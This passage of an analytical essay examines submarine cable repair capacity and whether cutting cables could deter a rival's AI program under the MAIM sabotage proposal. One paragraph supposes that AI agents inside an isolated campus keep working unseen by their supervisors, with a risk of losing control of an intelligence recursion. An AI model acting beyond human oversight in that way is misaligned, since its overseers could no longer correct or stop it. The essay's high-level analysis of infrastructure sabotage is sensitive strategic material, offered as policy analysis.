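According to ITU, the average wait for a repair at sea to begin rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. The numbers of repairs and repair ships hardly changed over that period, so ITU attributes the longer wait mainly to permits. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) gives a similar figure of a month and a half.

Most repairs start much sooner than that. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026) describes another part of ITU's report, which analyzes 3,053 repairs. Half of them began within 8 days, but a minority took so long that the average was 22.7. (This is still far below 50, probably because the two averages cover different years or different repairs.)

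Some of the long waits may also be harmless. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) reports that about half of all faults are shunt faults, in which damaged insulation disturbs the cable's power supply but leaves the fibers intact. Such a cable can often keep carrying data until a ship is free.

A repair company may need approval from telecom, port, customs, environmental and naval authorities. In disputed waters, it may need approval from more than one country. Some countries also reserve coastal shipping for their own vessels, so a foreign repair ship needs an exemption. Panayamadam cites a 947-day delay, the longest on record, caused entirely by regulation.

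Governments can cheaply reduce much of this delay. Britain authorizes repair ships in advance, and repairs there begin after about 8 days on average. Singapore has cut its approval time from a week to between three and five working days, and Malaysia has permanently exempted foreign cable ships from its coastal shipping rules.

### How many repair ships there are

*Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) counts about 22 ships in the world equipped to repair submarine cables. Other counts are about three times as high. Constable and colleagues list 62 cable ships, Brookes (2026), in *Part of Your World*, gives about 65 on behalf of US naval intelligence, and ITU gives about 70.

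The larger totals include ships that mainly lay new cables. Brookes counts about 20 whose main job is repair, and ITU counts 20 to 25. ITU also lists the ships under each maintenance agreement, in which cable owners pay to have a ship on call. These add up to 24 ships, but some are available for only part of the year, so together they are equivalent to 22 full-time ships. That makes 22 a good estimate of the ships on call, but more ships could repair a cable. In an emergency, owners could try to hire laying ships, though many would be busy with other projects.

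Nikolich and Gallo put the number of faults at 150 to 200 a year, or seven to nine for each of the 22 ships. At 14 days per repair, the average ship would be busy for about a quarter to a third of the year.

That leaves plenty of slack, and Nikolich and Gallo agree that the system easily handles ordinary faults, because operators can reroute traffic during a repair. A 2017 study sponsored by US intelligence, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Undersea Telecommunication Cables*, also found few disruptions for such a large and heavily used network, and attributed this partly to repair ships. Most cable owners who answered a survey by Constable and colleagues were satisfied with their repair services. Repairs stayed at around 200 a year from 2015 to 2024, although total cable length grew by 50%.

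The slack isn't evenly spread, however. Slightly more than half of all repairs are in Southeast Asia, where ships are often busy more than 80% or 90% of the time and repairs have to wait. Constable and colleagues consider 60% the most a fleet can work without a serious risk of queues. According to Digital Watch's *Anticipating and Mitigating Risks Along the Global Subsea Network*, a speaker from the International Cable Protection Committee said that a handful of "problem cables" use up half of the world's repair capacity each year. Retiring or rerouting those cables could free more ship time than anyone is likely to fund.

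### An aging fleet

Most repair ships are more than 20 or 30 years old, as Mok points out, and a cable ship lasts about 40 years. Constable and colleagues forecast that 15 ships will need replacing by 2040, five of them by 2030, and that Asia may need five more. They put the cost of these 20 ships at about $3 billion.

This assumes ships that can also lay cables, at around $150 million each. Ships built only for repairs would cost $105 million to $120 million, or $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion for all 20. Either total is less than the $5 billion that Mauldin expects companies to spend on new cables every year.

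The number of repair ships worldwide is a smaller problem than their age and location. Constable and colleagues expect annual repairs to rise by about a third by 2040, but they calculate that the world will then need at least 21.7 repair ships, almost exactly as many as it has today. If demand for bandwidth grows 10% faster than they assume, perhaps because of AI, the requirement rises to 26.4.

Shipowners hesitate to invest because a ship lasts for decades but a typical maintenance contract lasts five years. Even an old, paid-off ship costs $14 million to $16 million a year before it repairs any cables. Of the maintenance companies surveyed, 60% planned to buy ships within five to ten years, mostly as replacements, and the rest were unsure.

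Nobody could enlarge the fleet quickly after an attack. A new ship takes three to five years to design and build. Converting an existing one takes about a year, but prices for suitable ships have quadrupled in five years.

### Twelve cuts and three ships

Suppose 12 cables in an invented region break on the same day. Three repair ships serve the region, each repair takes 14 days including sailing, and the permits are already in hand. The ships repair three cables at a time, so they need four rounds:

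- 12 cables ÷ 3 ships = 4 rounds.
- 4 rounds × 14 days = 56 days.

The table shows how the result changes with more ships, slower permits, or spare cable in a nearby port, which is assumed to save three days per repair. The repair company applies for all 12 permits at once, so permits delay the work only at the start.

| Situation | Average cable returns after | Last cable returns after |
|---|---|---|
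| Three ships, permits in hand | 35 days | 56 days |
| Four ships | 28 days | 42 days |
| Six ships | 21 days | 28 days |
| Three ships, spare cable nearby | 27.5 days | 44 days |
| Three ships, permits take 30 days | 65 days | 86 days |
| Three ships, permits take 5 days | 40 days | 61 days |
| Four ships, spare cable nearby, permits in hand | 22 days | 33 days |

Cutting the permit time from 30 days to five restores the last cable 25 days sooner. Adding a fourth ship saves only 14 days and could cost more than $100 million. Panayamadam likewise argues that permit reform would bring results faster and for less money than new ships.

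The table understates the importance of spare cable, because a replacement section has to match the original. Four manufacturers make more than 95% of the world's supply, and custom parts can take from several months to more than a year. If one of the 12 owners had no suitable spare, its cable would stay broken for months, however many repair ships were available.

The first repair matters more to an AI service than the last, because one cable can carry the text output of many large campuses. A provider that had reserved capacity on one of the first three cables repaired could have a working text service after two weeks, while video and bulk data might take much longer to recover.

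These figures hold only if nobody cuts anything else. Nikolich and Gallo argue that an attacker only has to damage cables faster than ships can repair them. Three ships that each need 14 days per repair complete one every 4.7 days on average. If new cuts came more often than that, the queue would keep growing.

### Tonga, Vietnam and Shantou

The underwater landslide that followed Tonga's 2022 eruption put the country's only international cable out of service for five weeks. Full restoration, including the cable between Tonga's own islands, took almost 18 months. ITU attributes the delay to Tonga's remote location, the shortage of ships and dangerous conditions at sea. Repairs took this long even though there was no long queue of broken cables.

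Five of Vietnam's international cables were damaged within a short time in early 2023, and full restoration took about nine months. Vietnam is in the region with the longest repair queues, which probably contributed to the delay. Service would have improved before then as each cable came back.

In February 2023, a container ship dragged its anchor in a storm and broke four cables near Shantou, China. The water was less than 15 meters deep, too shallow for ordinary repair ships. The repair company already had a list of suitable local vessels, so it found a barge within hours. The barge arrived a week later, and all four cables were working within three weeks of the accident.

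Shantou had about as many broken cables as Vietnam but recovered in a small fraction of the time. The breaks were close together and near the coast, and the company had prepared for this kind of accident. Repairs would probably be slower if an attacker spread the damage over a wide area.

### Repairs in wartime

A repair ship in a war zone would be an easy target because it must stay still for a day or more at each joint. Its owner might be unable to get insurance, or the crew might refuse to go. A navy could escort the ship, but that would take warships away from other work, and it would have to decide which cables were worth the risk. The enemy might also control the waters above the break.

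Some of the repair ships might belong to the enemy. The Yokohama Zone, a repair agreement covering East Asia and part of the Pacific, relies on three companies. One of them, S.B. Submarine Systems in Shanghai, has repaired cables owned by Google and Meta. A Chinese state company controls its majority owner. American officials worry about the security of cables that Chinese ships repair. Nikolich and Gallo also point out that in a war China "could simply decline to sail".

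In the hypothetical queue, losing one of the three ships would delay the last repair from day 56 to day 84. But Nikolich and Gallo overstate how much the Pacific depends on this one agreement, since the ITU lists separate agreements with ships for the Asia-Pacific region, the South Pacific and the west coast of North America. China would also be at risk, because the other two companies in the Yokohama Zone are Japanese and South Korean and could refuse to repair Chinese cables.

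### Government repair ships

The US Navy retired its only cable ship, Zeus, in 2025 after four decades of service, so the American government no longer operates a repair ship. It relies on the Cable Security Fleet, a program that pays the owners of two American-flagged cable ships to keep them available in an emergency. Nikolich and Gallo want Congress to expand the program and give one federal authority the power to decide which cables are repaired first.

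Deciding the order of repairs in advance would take few resources and would help in any large emergency. More American ships would also help, but only if they added to the existing fleet. TeleGeography warns that allowing only American-flagged ships to make repairs would cripple repair capacity.

The European Union's 2025 action plan on cable security concluded that existing ships repair ordinary damage in a reasonable time but could not cope with simultaneous attacks in several seas. Officials have discussed a reserve fleet of emergency repair ships, possibly funded with both public and private money. The EU has since funded regional coordination centers, starting in the Baltic, according to Sofia Connect. India has considered buying a repair ship, and Japan has planned to subsidize its own industry.

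Only about a fifth of the people Constable and colleagues surveyed favored government support for buying ships. Most thought ship operators should pay, alone or with cable owners. But private companies have little reason to pay for ships that would be needed only in a war, so governments will probably have to fund any large reserve.

They would also have to find crews. ITU estimates that fewer than 1,000 people in the world are fully qualified to make the standard joint used in repairs, and many experienced technicians are close to retirement. Jointers have to requalify every two years and can lose their skills without regular practice, so a government could not keep a reserve ship idle in port and expect its crew to be ready when cables broke.

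## Cutting cables as a threat against a rival's AI program

A cable cut does limited, temporary damage to AI computing, but it could still be useful as a threat. A state that wants a rival to slow down only has to make the expected damage large enough to change the rival's plans. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal for deterring an AI program by threatening to damage it. The proposal doesn't mention cables, although a later review of the debate does.

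### The proposal

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might use it to develop weapons that no other country could match, or lose control of it and put every country in danger. They also argue that a state expecting sabotage would have less reason to start such a project.

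The activity of most concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

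1. Espionage against a developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt sabotage, such as deleting code or launching cyberattacks on data centers and power plants.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

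Hendrycks and colleagues don't include cutting cables in their escalation ladder for threats against a rival's AI program. They prefer cyberattacks and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Clancy and Naugle also leave network links out of their model of AI rivalry.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) lists cutting fiber-optic cables among China's options. It classes this as unattributed sabotage, one step above cyberattacks and below assassinations and missile strikes. Sabotage counts as effective only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. These multiply to about 25%. That figure covers every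 kind of sabotage, so the chance that cable cutting alone would succeed must be lower.

### Wildeford's criticism and the replies

The forecaster Peter Wildeford had already criticized MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an article he wrote with Delaney. The article lists what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear launch crosses a clear red line, other countries can see it coming, and the victim knows whom to retaliate against and can be confident of succeeding.

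They find little of this in MAIM. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Its rivals may not know how far it has got. Sabotage may fail, or the developer may move its work to another site. The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

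Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this criticism holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds, so MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. They propose an intelligence recursion as a red line and say that, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, but nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

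The reply is convincing about retaliation, but if MAIM works by disrupting projects, the disruption has to be serious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, doubts that it would be. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, and that a delay may not deter a country that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. In the war games it describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

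### The case for cutting cables

The best argument for adding cable cutting to the escalation ladder is that it is much less extreme than bombing a data center. It usually kills nobody, and crews can repair the damage. A state could cut a few cables as a warning and offer to stop if its rival agreed to talks. The rival could then back down without having lost its chips, which might make concessions easier.

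The possible losses are also large. Frazier notes that the biggest American cloud companies spent around $371 billion on data centers and computing in 2025, and argues that there is "no backup plan" if many of the twenty or so cables between Europe and North America fail.

For the threat to work against an AI program, six things have to be true:

1. The program depends on outside links.
2. The attacker can cut enough of them together.
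3. They stay cut long enough to matter.
4. The attacker can tolerate the harm to others.
5. The target knows who did it and why.
6. The target believes the threat.

### Whether the program needs its links

An AI program involves more than one training run. Developers fund research partly with revenue from customers, split some training between sites, and employ people in several cities. Some of their models learn on live websites. A long cable outage that disrupted all of this would hurt almost any developer.

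But a pretraining run on one campus can continue without outside links if its data, software and engineers are there. An intelligence recursion might need them even less. Suppose the 10,000 AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' example each write 100 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

- 10,000 researchers × 100 tokens per second = 1 million tokens per second.
- 1 million tokens per second × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes, or 16 megabits, per second.

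A single home satellite terminal might be able to carry every word off the campus, and most wouldn't have to leave because the researchers' code, experiments and chips could all be there. The first premise is therefore reasonable for a company's business and for training across distant sites, but weak for the project that MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

### Cutting enough links, and keeping them cut

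Frazier expects underwater drones to make simultaneous attacks cheaper, and reports that Iran appears to have developed some for attacking fixed targets and may have given them to the Houthis. Because companies share conduits and landing areas, one cut can affect several of them.

Isolating a campus still requires cutting every link to it. If a campus has six independent links and each attempted cut has a 90% chance of success, the chance of cutting all six is 0.9^6, or about 53%. With 12 links, it is about 28%. The attacker would also have to deal with satellite connections. Partitioning a group of sites is easier because two cuts can divide a ring. However, those cuts would probably have to be made on land, deep inside the rival's territory.

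Land cables are also quick to repair. If crews restored a route within two days each time, the attacker would have to isolate the campus about 90 times in a row to reach Delaney's threshold of six months, while the victim guarded the routes and built new ones.

A long outage is more plausible at sea than on land. In the earlier example, three ships needed 56 days to repair 12 cables, so an attacker could keep some cables out of service for six months with three or four attacks of that size. In a war, the repair ships might not sail at all. Even then, a program with its chips, data and staff in one large country would mainly lose foreign customers.

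### Harm to everyone else

A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably accept the side effects of cutting a cable. The cut might even seem humane compared with a missile strike.

Cutting cables to disrupt a rival's AI program harms people outside that program. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary services, so that sabotage spares data centers that only serve consumers. Cable cutting tends to disrupt those services more than AI training, because they depend more on outside links. The same cables may also carry hospital records, bank payments and emergency calls.

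Undersea cables also carry the traffic of third countries and perhaps of the attacker, so cutting them might lead countries that had stayed out of the dispute to side with the victim. Cutting a cable that served only one data center campus would avoid most of these problems, but a large campus is unlikely to rely on a single cable.

### Who did it, and why

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution works for sabotage that disables a project, because a developer whose training runs keep failing has a reason to stop even if it never learns who is responsible.

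The threat doesn't work as well for cables. Cable faults are common, and the Baltic cases show how hard it can be to prove that one was deliberate. If a cut looks like an accident, the target will repair it and carry on. Even if the target suspects sabotage, it can't easily tell that AI was the reason, since the cable also carries other traffic. It might instead suspect spying, preparation for an invasion or a dispute over sanctions.

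The attacker could privately tell its rival why it cut the cable, but it would then give up much of the deniability that made cables an attractive target. It could still deny responsibility in public, which might help both governments avoid a wider conflict. Combining a private explanation with a public denial is probably the best way to use a cable cut as a warning, but it requires the two governments to trust the messages they exchange during a crisis.

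### Whether the target believes the threat

States have made it easy to believe that they can cut cables. Mok describes a March 2025 report in the *South China Morning Post* about a Chinese device said to cut cables at depths of up to 4,000 meters. Some analysts thought the report exaggerated an early design that researchers had tested only in a shallow tank. Others suspected the purpose was "theater", to raise doubts about cables' reliability and push other countries into expensive precautions.

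A threat to cut cables can cost a rival money even if nobody carries it out. But a company that responds by adding routes and storing spare cable is harder to threaten again.

The target would probably find a threat to cut cables more believable than a threat to bomb data centers, because the attacker would risk less by carrying it out. But cable cuts also do less damage, so the threat is easier to ignore. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future is unlikely to give up its AI program to avoid a few weeks of poor connections. To change its mind, the attacker would have to suggest that something worse would follow, such as cyberattacks or missile strikes, and the threat would then depend on whether the target believed that. Cable cuts could support this larger threat as an early step in the escalation.

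### When a short delay is worth more

Fast AI research would make short delays more valuable. Repair crews can't work ten times faster because AI does, so each day of repairs would cost more progress. The table assumes that a cut stops all research:

| Length of outage | Progress lost at today's pace | Progress lost at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days, as for many repairs on land | 2 days | 20 days |
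| 14 days, for one repair at sea | 14 days | 140 days |
| 56 days, for the queue of 12 cables | 56 days | 560 days, or about a year and a half |

Both columns measure progress against today's pace. The developer still finishes only two, 14 or 56 days late, so the delay matters most to a rival that is close behind. If two countries are both moving at ten times today's pace and one is 30 days ahead, a 14-day stop for the leader would reduce its lead to 16 days. A country five years behind would gain almost nothing.

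People disagree about how long a recursion would take. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis thinks one could take only days or weeks. If it took two weeks, even a two-day outage would be a serious interruption, but the attacker would have to notice the recursion and act almost immediately.

All of this assumes cutting the cables stops the research. If AI agents are working inside one campus, they may keep working while their supervisors in another city can no longer see what they are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping a recursion under control would take constant correction, so a state that cut the links because it feared a loss of control could make one more likely. Staff on the campus could still shut the machines down if the company had given them the authority and they realized something was wrong.

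### How this compares with destroying chips

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates what a rival could gain by destroying AI chips. It has four steps:

1. Choose a level of AI capability and estimate the computing power needed to reach it, allowing for better algorithms.
2. Forecast how much computing power the United States and China will have.
3. Estimate how quickly that computing power will improve the algorithms.
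4. Remove some of the chips and see how much later each country reaches the chosen level.

In the scenarios, attacks delayed the rival's AI program by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if they came in the last year before superintelligence. Destroying up to 90% of a country's existing chips had surprisingly little effect, because companies were adding new ones so quickly. Attacks on chip factories caused a much longer delay if they came early, but lost their value once developers had most of the chips they needed. The attacker did best by attacking both chips and factories, then continuing to destroy 90% of the new chips each month.

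The victim can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the leading developer got 90% of them and used them all for AI research, which nearly canceled the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After a smaller attack, the leading developer could end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the victim keeps building at the planned rate. Investors might refuse to pay for data centers that a rival keeps destroying, in which case the government would have to pay for them. The model also leaves out what war would do to the rest of the economy.

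Cable cuts compare badly even with these results. They destroy no chips, so the victim can resume work when the links return. To delay a program by a year with cable cuts alone, an attacker would have to stop all the program's work for a year. Cutting off customers could even speed up research for a while. In the model, customers initially use 37% of the leading developer's most advanced computing power. If they all lost access and the developer could use those chips for research, its research computing would rise from 63% of the total to 100%, an increase of nearly 60%.

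Cable cuts could interfere with pooling chips across distant sites, because the chips need fast links to train one model together. But the developer could instead run separate experiments at each site, which need much less communication. The main advantage of cutting cables is that it carries less risk of starting a war than the modeled strikes, which would have to hit several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear power.

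### What the attacker would no longer see

MAIM depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. Espionage is the first step on its escalation ladder, and Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on. They also want states to open their projects to inspection, so that no one attacks because of a rumor.

If the attacker isolated a campus, its hackers would lose their usual way in, along with the chance to steal the model or tamper with its training. Cameras that report to foreign inspectors would lose their connection. The attacker could still learn something from satellite images and human agents, but it would know less about the project at a time when both sides were most nervous.

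A state that cuts a rival's cables might lose its access to the rival's network even after the cables are repaired, because a company that had learned to work without outside links might decide to keep its most important cluster disconnected. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see one another's projects and be able to disrupt them without missiles. By that reasoning, a state that already has good access to a rival's network should want the cables to stay intact.

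Cutting cables can improve the attacker's intelligence gathering in one way, by forcing the victim to send its messages over lines that the attacker can read.

### Britain and the German cables in 1914

Britain cut Germany's undersea cables at the start of the First World War. The cable ship *Alert* left Dover in the early hours of August 5, 1914, the day after Britain declared war. Within hours it had cut almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. According to a US Department of Defense history, which names the wrong ship, the crew cut five cables and returned a few days later to remove several thousand feet of them.

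Germany then had to send telegrams to the Americas through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory, as the US Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram* explains. Britain was ready to read them because it had placed censors in telegraph offices across its empire. Those censors handled 80 million messages during the war.

The most famous interception was the Zimmermann Telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered American territory to Mexico. The United States, still neutral, had agreed to let German diplomats use its diplomatic channels. British codebreakers intercepted the message as it passed over British territory, according to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

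Historians differ on whether Britain planned this from the start. The BBC says the original aim was mainly to stop Germany from communicating. Cox (2016), in the US Navy history *H-002-1*, says the plan dated from 1911 and was meant to push German messages onto wireless or other routes that Britain could intercept. The first censors were at work before the *Alert* sailed, so Britain had at least prepared to control the traffic, even if it didn't foresee how much it would learn.

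Cutting Germany's cables took a few hours but never completely isolated the country. Germany had built wireless stations in its colonies so that it wouldn't have to rely on British cables, and Allied forces made capturing them a priority, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Wireless Telegraphy* (2014). The article also describes how a German state news agency kept sending reports by wireless to Europe, the Americas and East Asia. Closing these wireless links took military campaigns on several continents.

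Britain was much harder to cut off. Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* describes a 1911 government study that found an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa. When Germans attacked the cable station on the Cocos Islands in November 1914, they cut a fake cable that the staff had made, and the station kept working.

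Britain's success depended on conditions that few attackers would have today. It had the stronger navy and owned much of the network that Germany had to use once its own cables were cut. It could also break German codes, which is how it read the Zimmermann Telegram. A modern AI developer would encrypt its traffic before sending it over a satellite or a foreign cable. An attacker might still learn who was communicating and how much, but would be unlikely to read the messages.

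Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables in the First World War to stop messages, and cutting a cable does that directly. A state that wants to stop a rival's AI program has to stop its computing, most of which can happen inside the data center campus. Britain was also not using the cables as a threat, since it cut them after the war had begun, when it no longer had to persuade Germany of anything.
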